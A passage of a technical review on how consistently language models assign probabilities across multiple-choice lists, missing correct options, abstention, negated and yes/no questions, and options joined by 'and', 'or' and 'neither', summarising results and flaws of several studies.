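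Khan and colleagues also split each long list into two-option questions that paired the correct option with each incorrect one. Laya chose the correct option in every pair about as often as it answered the full question correctly, and the two rates differed by at most 4.7 percentage points. But combining the odds from the pairs as IIA requires gave a probability for the correct option that was wrong by 9 to 23 points on average.

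In 22 to 38 per cent of Laya's errors on the longest lists, Laya had picked the correct option in every two-option question. These errors violate property alpha, because Laya chose an option from the full list that it had rejected when the only alternative was the correct one. Option order may explain some of these errors, because the researchers shuffled the options in each full question.

### Which shifts are errors

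A change in the odds can be justified, and the largest shift in the Jev study is the easiest to defend. IIA applies to factual questions when the options exclude each other, but a label and its paraphrase are either both right or both wrong. A coherent model should therefore keep the correct label at 0.656 and may divide the remaining 0.344 between the two wordings of the wrong label in any proportion. By that standard, Jev's average error after the paraphrase was added was 0.016, while a model that followed Luce's axiom would be off by about 0.17.

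Labels similar to the rival are a harder case, because a category's meaning often depends on the other categories in the list. If a customer writes "someone took my wallet" and the list has "lost card" but not "stolen card", then "lost card" is a reasonable choice. Adding "stolen card" narrows what "lost card" covers, so "lost card" should lose probability relative to every other label. This could explain some of the shift that Rajput and colleagues found for similar labels.

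The result for the unrelated labels is hard to justify in the same way. A news topic in a list of bank labels might suggest that the list is badly made, but it is not evidence about which of two bank labels fits the message. The 0.20 nats in that case are probably a small but real error.

The answers to the survey question about the importance of family in *Measuring the Machine* form a scale. Removing "not at all important" makes "not very important" the lowest answer, so it has to cover the people who would have chosen the missing one. Its probability should rise, but only by the small amount that the missing answer had. The rise described earlier was much larger, and the change in meaning gives no reason for "very important" to lose probability. The thesis presents its figures as an illustration from an older generation of models, so they are weak evidence of how common the effect is now.

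Even a reasonable shift in probability causes problems for software that compares probabilities from different lists. If a developer sets a threshold of 0.70 using a list of ten labels and later adds twenty more, the probability for the same text may cross that threshold. Rajput and colleagues advise developers to compare probabilities only within one list and to set new thresholds when the list changes.

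### When the correct option is missing

Removing the correct option is a different test, because no good answer remains. How a coherent model should respond depends on which other answers the question allows. If the wording still implies that one of the listed options is right, the model has to divide all its probability among wrong options, and it can look confident as a result. Suppose it gave 0.94 to the correct option, 0.05 to one wrong option and 0.01 to another. After the removal, it should give the wrong options 0.83 and 0.17, so high confidence in a wrong option is not in itself a violation.

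If the list includes "none of the above", that option covers everything the list leaves out, so it should take over the probability of the missing answer. The model in the example should give "none of the above" a probability of at least 0.94.

In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six video question-answering models failed this test badly. They gave "none of the above" almost no probability and chose a wrong option with nearly as much confidence as they had shown when the correct option was available. Ignorance may explain some of this, since a model that gave the correct option little probability has little to shift to "none of the above" when that option is gone.

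Decision models were better at picking "none of the above" when the wrong options were plainly wrong. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Jev and similar models picked it on 93 to 100 per cent of lists filled with random choices. When the list held the item's own wrong options, which were more plausible, the rate was 79 to 88 per cent for questions about text passages and 7 to 37 per cent for cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

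The idea that models pick the least wrong option dates from work on older systems. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then replaced the correct option with "none of the above". ChatGPT-4o chose "none of the above" on about 60 per cent of general-knowledge questions, and LLaMA 3 8B on 18 per cent.

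Their explanation was that a model ranks the options without judging whether the best one is correct. The answers to yes/no questions supported this. LLaMA 3 70B had chosen the right option from the list for every question tested, but when asked about each option separately, it accepted 97 per cent of the correct ones and rejected only 42 per cent of the wrong ones.

Models sometimes worked out the correct answer but still failed to reject the listed options. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways ...*, gave models school arithmetic problems whose correct choice was always "Something else". GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80 per cent of them but chose "Something else" on only 17 per cent. Some models kept recalculating until their result matched a listed number. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, chose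 correctly on 98 per cent, so this weakness was already disappearing in 2024.

### Obedience to an instruction to choose

A model may pick a wrong option because it fails to see that every option is wrong, or because it is following an instruction to pick one. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) varied the instruction to see how much it mattered. One of their questions was a simple sum with two wrong numbers as options and an instruction to respond only with A or B. One version of the prompt included a hint that the answer might not be among the options, another had no hint, and a third included an instruction to choose even if both options were wrong.

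The table shows how often a model objected or gave the correct sum instead of choosing. The first column of figures is its accuracy when one of the two options was correct.

| Model | Correct option present | Warned that it may be missing | No hint | Ordered to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
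| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after RLHF | 89% | 53% | 16% | 16% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of a model obeying the prompt. Adding a one-sentence warning raised its rate of objecting from almost zero to 99 per cent, so it could evidently tell that both numbers were wrong. GPT-4o's result is ambiguous because even the prompt with the warning demanded an answer of A or B. Four other models objected more often when the researchers either removed that demand or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

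Góral and colleagues conclude that training a model to be helpful can weaken its judgment. Their comparison of Qwen2-Math-7B before and after RLHF (training on human preferences) fits that view, but DeepSeekMath-7B objected every time after the same kind of training. Base models also follow instructions less closely in general, so their high scores may partly reflect a failure to answer with a single letter as instructed rather than better judgment.

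Requiring a model to choose one of the listed options is a poor test of its logic. A person who picks the closer of two wrong numbers when told to has not claimed that it is right. A tester can call the model's answer inconsistent only if the model was allowed to reject all the options.

The researchers also gave 50 people a test with three unanswerable questions. They report that over 80 per cent of participants struggled with these, but their other figures contradict this. Participants spotted 2.02 of the three on average, or 101 in total, and 14 people spotted none. The other 36 must therefore have missed only 7 of a possible 108, so at most 21 of the 50 people (42 per cent) missed any.

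### Penalties and permission to abstain

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the conflict between the two explanations by letting the model decline to answer. They took ten-option mathematics questions, deleted the correct option and allowed the answer "ABSTAIN". Under the scoring rule given in the prompt, a correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0. The main version of the prompt also included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct, so a model that picked any of the remaining options was disobeying it.

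The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in three separate runs with the full list, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the failures. The table shows how often some of the models still picked a wrong option.

| Model | Accuracy with the full list | Wrong option picked, scoring rule only | Wrong option picked, told to abstain if none is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
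| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 23.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 96.5% | 21.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |

With the explicit instruction, GPT-5 picked a wrong option on 10.2 per cent of the questions it had solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.4 per cent, so obedience cannot explain these failures.

The size of the penalty made almost no difference. For GPT-5-mini the rate was 13.1 per cent with a penalty of half a point, 12.8 with one point and 13.2 with two. If p is the probability that an option is correct and c is the penalty, picking it pays off on average when

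4p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(4 + c)

The threshold is 0.11 for half a point, 0.20 for one point and 0.33 for two. A model that decided whether to answer based on its chance of being right would abstain more often as the threshold rose, unless it was nearly certain either way. The flat rates suggest that the models had settled on an option and that answering was not a close decision.

Two of GPT-5-mini's answers show how this can happen. One question asked for the sum of an infinite series, about 1.58198. With the full list, the model chose 1.581, the keyed option. Without that option, it calculated the same sum and chose 1.618 as the closest number. The keyed option was also slightly off, so the model had to accept an approximation even to get the original question right, though 1.618 is a much worse one.

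The other question asked how large a graph must be to guarantee one of two patterns of connections. The model found the correct answer, 3, and noticed that it was missing from the list. It then chose 6, guessing that the question was meant to be a better-known one with that answer. That would be sensible in an exam with a misprint, but the prompt included instructions for what to do if no choice was correct.

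These tests also need questions whose keyed answer is the only correct option. Kim and Jung discarded 119 of their 1,237 questions because the key was wrong or another option was also correct. In one, the keyed answer was the ratio 1:04, but the options also included the equivalent 15:60. Without this filtering, GPT-5's failure rate would have been 13.5 per cent instead of 10.2.

Failure rates were much higher outside mathematics. On general-knowledge questions it had solved, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42 per cent of the time. The remaining options in such questions may be partly right, so rejecting all of them is less clearly correct. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested eleven models on questions with the correct option deleted and told them they could answer "none". They picked a listed option on 12 to 97.5 per cent of the questions.

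### Abstaining too often

A model could score perfectly on all these tests by always answering "none", so a tester also has to measure how often it answers "none" when the correct option is present. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) did this with questions about plants, crops and similar subjects, 30 per cent of which lacked the correct option. On those questions, the models picked a wrong option 32 to 60 per cent of the time when the wrong options were plausible. Models that answered "none" more often also did so on questions with a correct option. Because these made up 70 per cent of the test, most of the extra "none" answers were wrong.

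Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found a similar problem in logic questions. Three models judged whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements. Adding the option "Unknown" lowered their accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and they chose it on 34.5 per cent of the questions. Adding it to ordinary four-option questions had little effect.

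Some of this loss is reasonable. If the only options are "true" and "false", the statements must settle the matter. Adding "Unknown" removes that guarantee, so a model that has not found a proof may sensibly answer that there is none. The models were also less accurate on these questions to begin with. When the researchers asked them again without "Unknown", the models got about 66 per cent right, compared with 79 per cent on the whole set.

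That explanation does not cover the results when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word. The models chose "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". A meaningless third option should get no probability, but the models treated it as a meaningful answer.

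## When a statement is negated or asked as yes or no

A yes/no question gives the model only one statement to judge, so there is no list of options to distort the answer. It also allows one of the simplest consistency checks, which is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. In the test by Li and colleagues, Jev's sums were close to one. Those of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, were further off, by an amount that depended heavily on the readout.

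### Ten questions about each item

The test had 160 items, each with three mutually exclusive labels. For 100 items, the model had to decide whether one sentence guarantees another (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For the other 60, it had to decide whether passages from a medical paper support an affirmative, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question. Each item had three yes/no questions per label ("X", "not X" and "Y or Z") and one multiple-choice question. The model received each question in a separate request, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off.

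Three labels per item give 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average departure from one | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the pair | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Under the first-token readout, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, or 41 per cent. When it wrote its probabilities down, it rarely rejected both, and more often made the opposite error of accepting both. Qwen appears between four and five times as incoherent as Jev when measured only by first-token probabilities, but about twice as incoherent when measured by stated probabilities.

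How the models rank depends on which score is used. A pair of Qwen's stated probabilities was less likely than a pair of Jev's to miss a sum of one by more than 0.1, because most of Qwen's were 0.95 or 0.05. Two such values either sum to exactly one or miss by 0.90. Qwen's stated answers therefore contain fewer errors than Jev's, but larger ones.

### What the controls rule out

A difference in confidence does not explain why Jev looked more coherent. Li and colleagues found 253 pairs where Jev and Qwen's first-token readout gave the plain statement similar probabilities. On these pairs, Jev's average departure was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so the gap was as large as before.

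Double negatives such as "not contradiction" do not explain the gap either. Removing the two labels that cause them raised Qwen's first-token departure to 0.385, because Qwen had done best on those labels. Noise explains little, since a coherent model as variable as Jev would have missed by only about 0.013. Dropping the questions on which Qwen put little probability on "yes" and "no" changed almost nothing. The answers still carried information about the correct label, which had the highest "yes" probability on 64 per cent of items for Jev and 56 per cent for Qwen.

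Jev contradicted itself mainly when it was uncertain, but Qwen also did so often when it was confident. Jev's average departure was 0.142 when its answer to the plain statement was within 0.2 of one half, and 0.018 when it was at least 0.4 away. Qwen's first-token readout rejected both statements in 26 per cent of even its most confident pairs. A program that sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore catch most of Jev's contradictions but miss many of Qwen's.

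Jev's remaining errors may have little to do with negation, because the controls do not rule out a general sensitivity to wording. The test used only one wording for each kind of question. Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its departure on negation. An earlier audit that Li and colleagues cite also found that negation disturbed Jev's answers no more than rewording a question did.

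Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran the missing control on three small models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They simulated agents that repeatedly tell each other how probable a claim is. Each agent sees the claim, its own previous probability and its neighbours' probabilities. To make the opposite question, Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its only alternative and every probability p with 1 − p. For example, an agent that previously gave "the token is red" a probability of 0.25 is now shown "the token is blue" with a previous probability of 0.75. The agent's new probabilities for the two claims should sum to one.

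The departures were two to ten times as large as the changes that paraphrasing produced, so wording sensitivity alone does not explain them. Neither does difficulty with the word "not", because both statements were affirmative. Adding an explicit "not" made two of the models less consistent and one more consistent.

When the prompt included evidence about which outcome had occurred, 215 of Qwen3-4B's 288 pairs still summed to exactly one. The average departure from one across all 288 pairs was 0.17, so the other 73 must have missed by about 0.67 on average. This resembles the rare but large errors in the bigger Qwen model's stated probabilities. On 2,304 agent states from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's pairs summed to 1.18 on average. Such errors can spread in a simulation because each answer becomes part of the next question. With all three models, two groups of agents that started as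 exact mirror images no longer mirrored each other after five rounds.

### Which wording gets too many "yes" answers

On every item with three exclusive labels, a coherent model's "yes" probabilities must average one third for the single labels and two thirds for the negated statements. Comparing a model's averages with these values can show which kind of question causes the inconsistency, even without the correct answers. The table gives the averages calculated from Li and colleagues' figures.

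| Question | Required | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| The label is not X | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The label is Y or Z | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.43 | – |

Jev's inconsistency on negation comes mostly from giving too much probability to the plain statements. The same error largely explains why its single-label probabilities sum to 1.14, since the excess counts once when a statement is paired with its negation but three times when the three labels are added up.

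Qwen's first-token readout put too little probability on "yes" for every kind of question. The shortfall was largest for "Y or Z", which does not contain the word "not", so the problem seems to be with statements that cover all labels but one, however they are phrased. The stated probabilities were almost right for plain statements and too high for negated ones.

A lean towards "yes" or "no" explains only part of the error. If all pairs erred in the same direction, the average size of the error would equal the size of the average signed error. For Jev, these are 0.064 and 0.054, so the lean accounts for most of the error. For Qwen's stated probabilities, they are 0.122 and 0.054, so more than half of the error varies from item to item.

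The lean towards "yes" or "no" also differs between models and situations. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree with what they are asked. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured the lean by asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. When the prompt added social pressure, the lean moved towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and type of pressure, and towards "yes" in 9. A tester therefore cannot measure a model's lean once and apply the same correction in every situation.

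An older explanation fits part of Jev's pattern. In 2024 Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models for the probabilities of weather and political events. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero, and those with more plus terms came out too high. The researchers suggested that each answer is a compromise between the model's estimate and a prior expectation centred on one half. Such a pull towards the middle would raise the average for Jev's single labels from 0.33 to 0.38 and lower the average for the opposite statements from 0.67 to 0.62. The average for "Y or Z" did fall to 0.62, but the average for "not X" stayed at 0.67. This mismatch breaks complementarity, because an equal pull on both statements would have kept their sum at one.

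### The same option on its own and in a list

A label should get the same probability in a yes/no question as in a multiple-choice list, but Li and colleagues found an average difference of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen's first-token readout. Rescaling the three "yes" probabilities to sum to one reduced Qwen's difference to 0.085 but left Jev's at 0.096, so Jev's excess of "yes" does not explain its difference. The labels' relative probabilities must therefore differ between the two forms, and a threshold that works for one form may be wrong for the other.

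Asking all ten questions in one request left Jev's average departure on negation unchanged at 0.064, as one would expect from a model that evaluates each question in isolation.

Choosing from a list usually gave better answers than judging each option separately. Rajput and colleagues had Jev judge each option separately and took the one with the highest "yes" probability. This method was correct 78.5 per cent of the time, even with every tie counted in its favour, against 85.4 per cent when Jev chose from the list. One advantage of the separate judgements was that adding options hardly changed them.

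*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* compared lists with yes/no questions when several options were correct. It accepted every option above a threshold, and chose the best threshold for each form. Models did better with lists in eight of the nine comparisons across three models and three datasets, even though yes/no probabilities do not have to add up to one and so can all be high. The exception was Liquid d1 on court cases. On questions that needed two passages, Jev picked exactly the right passages 62 per cent of the time from lists and 29 per cent from yes/no questions.

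The difference may come partly from what the questions mean. One question asked which tennis player is older, and answering it required two passages. When asked whether each passage supports the answer, Jev gave "yes" probabilities of only 0.31 and 0.14. Neither player's birth date is enough on its own, so there is some reason to answer "no" when a model sees one passage at a time.

### Negated prompts in text models

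Negating a prompt often shifts a language model's probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to make the right answer the more likely one. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. The right word was more likely on 45 to 58 per cent of the negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97 per cent of the same prompts without the negation. Yet adding the negation moved the odds in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time. For example, if it lowered the odds of "frog" over "mammal" from 50:1 to 3:1, "frog" would still be the more likely word.

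Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the networks' later layers, which favour words associated with the negated term. When they blocked attention to the rest of the prompt in those layers, Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45 to 66 per cent. Qwen's first-token answers in the ten-question test also responded only partly to negation. The average probability of the entailment label rose from 0.11 for the plain statement to 0.42 for the negated one, far short of the 0.89 needed for the two to sum to 1.

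A next word can have a low probability because many other words could follow, so a low probability does not always mean that a model treats the statement as unlikely. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model that assigned "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". Adjusting for the number of plausible continuations raised these figures to 0.58 and 0.001. After this adjustment, models still did poorly on tests of negation and related constraints, and larger models satisfied some constraints less often than smaller ones.

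Newer models also have trouble with negated open questions. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that a model had answered correctly and negated them, for example "What is not the capital of Spain?". The models changed their answer in only 29 to 63 per cent of cases (60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna) and otherwise repeated the original answer, such as "Madrid". The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, the reverse of Jev's pattern.

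People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat "not" as a typing error. Yoon and colleagues also found a mechanism inside the networks. Negation weakens the original answer and strengthens a favoured alternative, such as "Paris", but this effect can be too weak to displace an answer with strong support.

### "Is it incorrect?" and "Is it not correct?"

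The wording of a negated question can affect a model's accuracy more than the question's logic does. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models about simple inferences. For example, if Savir must be at the party, is it true that he will probably be there? Accuracy stayed between 68 and 71 per cent across five affirmative wordings but ranged from 29 to 58 per cent across five negated ones. Accuracy was lowest for "Does it not follow that ...?".

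The researchers also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid".

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" | Accuracy, "not correct" | "Yes" answers, "incorrect" | "Yes" answers, "not correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

Sonnet's accuracy of 17.5 per cent is far below chance, so confusion is unlikely to explain it. The model probably interpreted "Is it not correct that ...?" as "Isn't it correct that ...?", where "yes" means that the conclusion is correct. On that reading, Sonnet's accuracy was 82.5 per cent.

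*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found the same ambiguity within single replies. After a negative question, the opening "yes" or "no" disagreed with the sentence that followed. Depending on the language and the construction, "yes" can mean either that the question's negative wording is right or that the fact being asked about is true. Reading only the first token can therefore record the opposite of what the model goes on to write. The "Is it true that ...?" wording that Li and colleagues used avoids most of this risk.

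Models can also perform worse when a tester gives the word "no" an unusual meaning. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), models judged whether answers were correct, and in one condition "No" meant correct. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.48 in that condition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.75 when "0" meant correct. The larger Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.80 with "No" and 0.84 with "0", so the choice of word affected its score much less.

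Some of the errors that Hasan and colleagues count are debatable. The premise that Savir might be at the party doesn't settle whether he will probably be there. The answer key has "no" for "Is it true that it is probable ...?" and "yes" for "Is it false that it is probable ...?", but a model could reasonably answer "no" to both. Asking whether the conclusion is valid or invalid removes the ambiguity. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, scored 100 per cent with those wordings and 85 per cent with "true" and "false". Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because some other models did worse with "valid" and "invalid".

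The same doubt affects their main result, that only 9 of the 29 models beat chance when each is scored by the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". But the weakest models clearly favour one answer regardless of the question. On affirmative questions, Qwen3-0.6B said "yes" to nearly everything, so it judged 99.7 per cent of the valid inferences correctly but only 3 per cent of the invalid ones.

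### Why GPT-5 came so close to perfect

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found almost no violations of complementarity. They asked GPT-5 to rate how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states in 2020, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. They ran the questions 553 times, each time giving GPT-5 the age, gender, education and home state of a person who took part in an earlier study.

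The probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state should sum to one. The people's pairs missed by 0.248 on average and GPT-5's by 0.00004. GPT-5's misses total about 7 percentage points over 1,659 pairs, so if each miss was at least one point, at most about seven pairs failed to sum to one. GPT-5 put Trump 84 points ahead of Biden in Montana and 39 points behind in Michigan, so it was not giving everyone 50 per cent.

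Hasan and colleagues argue that their results contradict the idea that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability. But they did not test GPT-5, and the studies differ in several other ways.

| Study and model | Opposite of the statement | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5 | The rival wins | Stated probability, reasoning on, recent answers visible | Average departure 0.00004 |
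| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | "Not X" | Stated probability, reasoning off, separate requests | Average departure 0.122 |
| Imel and Qi, Qwen3-4B on simulation states | The claim negated, with all probabilities reversed | Stated probability, small model, separate requests | Average departure 0.190 |
| Hasan and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | "Incorrect" or "not correct" | Yes/no answer | Accuracy 63% or 30% |

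The readout alone cannot explain the difference, because the first three tests all used stated probabilities. The most important factor may be that GPT-5 could see its last seven answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it reached the second question of a pair, it could always see its answer to the first and subtract that number from 100. It also never had to interpret "not" in these questions, and its default setting let it reason before answering. The other tests presented each question separately, so a model had to produce matching numbers without seeing its earlier answers.

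Imannezhad and colleagues doubt that the memory of earlier answers made much difference, but they did not test this by varying it. One of their results supports them. GPT-5's probabilities for the four possible combinations of winners in two states added up to within 0.001 of 1, although it may not have had all its earlier answers in view. People had also answered the single-state questions together in one block, and their sums were still far off.

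The results are therefore compatible. GPT-5 can give complementary numbers when it reasons and can see its recent answers, while other models, and perhaps GPT-5 too, contradict themselves when they answer separate questions immediately. A direct test would ask GPT-5 the ten questions about each item in separate requests, first with default reasoning and then with minimal reasoning.

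## When options are joined by "and", "or" and "neither"

To judge a compound option, a model has to judge each statement inside it and then apply the operator, the word that joins the statements. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) uses the example "What would you use to write on a whiteboard?". A marker and a dry-erase pen are right answers, and chalk is a wrong one. The table adds another wrong answer, a paintbrush, and applies each operator to three pairs.

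| Pair | "X and Y" | "X or Y" | "Neither X nor Y" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, dry-erase pen | correct | correct | wrong |
| Marker, chalk | wrong | correct | wrong |
| Chalk, paintbrush | wrong | wrong | correct |

If a model wrongly picks "a marker and chalk", it may have misjudged chalk or contradicted itself. A separate question about chalk would show which, but most published results give only accuracy on the compound options.

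### Two benchmarks of paired answers

*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, January 2026) is a benchmark built from 5,000 questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-4o-mini wrote extra answers to each question, then cut them down to three right and four wrong ones. One question dropped out, and a program joined the answers in pairs to make four versions of each of the remaining 4,999, for a total of 19,996 items. In three versions, all four options use the same operator, while in the fourth, the mixed version, the operators can differ between options. Every item has exactly one correct option.

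LOGICAL-SATA followed in August 2026. It has the same format, but its questions are about passages of text. The right and wrong answers come from human labels in an older benchmark, SATA-Bench. It has 5,400 items made from 1,350 questions.

The table shows macro-F1 scores from both benchmarks, which average a measure of success over the four answer letters. On these tests macro-F1 is usually within a point of accuracy, so guessing would score about 25. "Letter" means the model had to answer at once, and "steps" means it reasoned in writing first.

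| Benchmark | Model | Prompt | "And" | "Or" | "Neither" | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA | Llama-3.1-8B | steps | 70.1 | 62.3 | 13.9 | 46.1 |
| LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA | Llama-3.3-70B | letter | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 | 53.0 |
| LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | letter | 84.1 | 76.7 | 23.5 | 60.9 |
| LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | letter | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 | 61.8 |
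| LOGICAL-SATA | Llama-3.1-8B | letter | 69.0 | 60.5 | 15.2 | 38.5 |
| LOGICAL-SATA | Llama-3.3-70B | steps | 86.3 | 78.6 | 28.9 | 53.4 |

On "neither" questions, several scores are well below chance, so these models must favour wrong options. One question asks where you buy a glass of wine. The correct option is "neither public park nor home kitchen", but Llama-3.1-8B chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen". A model that ignores "neither" and picks the most plausible places will nearly always be wrong, because the correct option is the only one that doesn't name a right answer.

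In the August paper, Junias and Pacheco compare the order of difficulty with a theory of human reasoning. According to the theory, "and" requires people to keep one possibility in mind, "or" requires several, and negation adds to the burden. The theory could explain scores that fall towards 25, but not scores that fall below it.

Mistakes about the single answers explain part of the problem. In the January study, Llama-3.1-8B classified 79 per cent of them correctly. When a program applied the operators to those judgements, it got 68 per cent of the "and" items and 47 per cent of the "neither" items right. The model's own accuracy on "neither" was 14 per cent, so much of the loss must arise when it combines the judgements itself. A better way of combining them, covered in the next section, raised the "neither" scores in the August study to 76.8 and 73.4.

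The model also had trouble with operators even when it did not need to judge the answers itself. Junias and Pacheco told it which answers were plausible and asked whether a pair satisfied the operator. It was right 69 per cent of the time for "and", 59 per cent for "neither" and 52 per cent for "or".

### How far to trust the "neither" scores

The "neither" items are oddly worded. "Neither public park nor home kitchen" is true of places to buy wine, but it does not answer where to buy it. The prompt includes an instruction to select the correct option but no explanation of what makes a "neither" option correct. This omission cannot fully explain the low scores, because adding three solved examples that show the rule lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 12.1 to 7.5 on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA and from 15.2 to 11.0 on LOGICAL-SATA. In a very small test, people got seven of ten "neither" items right.

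Some of the answer keys are also wrong. Two people checked the answers to 250 questions, and a third settled disagreements. They found the keys correct for 96 per cent of the "or" items and 89 per cent of the "and" items, but only 74 per cent of the "neither" items. A model with perfect judgement might therefore score only about 74 on "neither", which is still far above the scores in the table.

The wrong keys are another reason to doubt the high scores of models trained on the benchmark. After training, Llama-3.1-8B matched the key on 89.6 per cent of the "neither" items. If the test kept the original keys, the model must have matched a wrong key on at least 16 per cent of those items. It probably learned both the operator and GPT-4o-mini's tendencies.

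Some items can be solved without knowing anything about the subject. "What do horses do to get energy?" has these options:

- graze on pasture or rest in stables
- play in fields or nibble on flowers
- play in fields or rest in stables
- nibble on flowers or rest in stables

If resting in stables were right, three options would be correct, but only one can be. The same reasoning rules out playing in fields and nibbling on flowers, which leaves grazing.

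In the August study, this kind of reasoning was enough to determine the answer to 4.30 per cent of the LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA items with human-checked answers and 5.15 per cent of the LOGICAL-SATA items. Nearly all of these were "or" items, and none were "neither" items. The check does not count items where the structure eliminates only some of the wrong options, so the structure helps more often than these figures suggest. Such a shortcut cannot explain the low "neither" scores, because it would raise them.

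Most of the tested models were small or had to answer immediately. Llama-3.3-70B's "neither" score on LOGICAL-SATA rose from 18.9 to 28.9 when it reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash Preview did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The collapse is therefore well supported for small models and those that answer immediately, but it may not extend to the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

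### LogiHard's compound options

In May 2026, Liu, Weng and colleagues tested stronger models in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, using a method called LogiHard. LogiHard takes a question with four options and one correct answer, lists the options as statements I to IV, and writes new options about those statements. The model must select every new option that is true.

For example, the statements for the Madagascar item from the start of this report would be I Atlantic, II Indian, III Pacific and IV Arctic, and only II is true. The table gives six possible new options and the lowest difficulty tier that allows each one.

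| New option | True? | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Only II | yes | Easy |
| II or III | yes | Medium |
| Not IV | yes | Hard |
| Not III and not IV | yes | Expert |
| I or III | no | Medium |
| None of the four | no | Easy |

The questions come from exams such as the Chinese civil service examination and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Liu and colleagues kept the 2,000 hardest of 6,235 questions, judging difficulty by the length and structure of another model's reasoning. They transformed 539 of these and left the other 1,461 unchanged.

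All twelve models scored much lower on the transformed items. The table shows six of them and the 30 graduate-level volunteers.

| | Original form | Transformed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 38.3% | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 31.7% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 30 |
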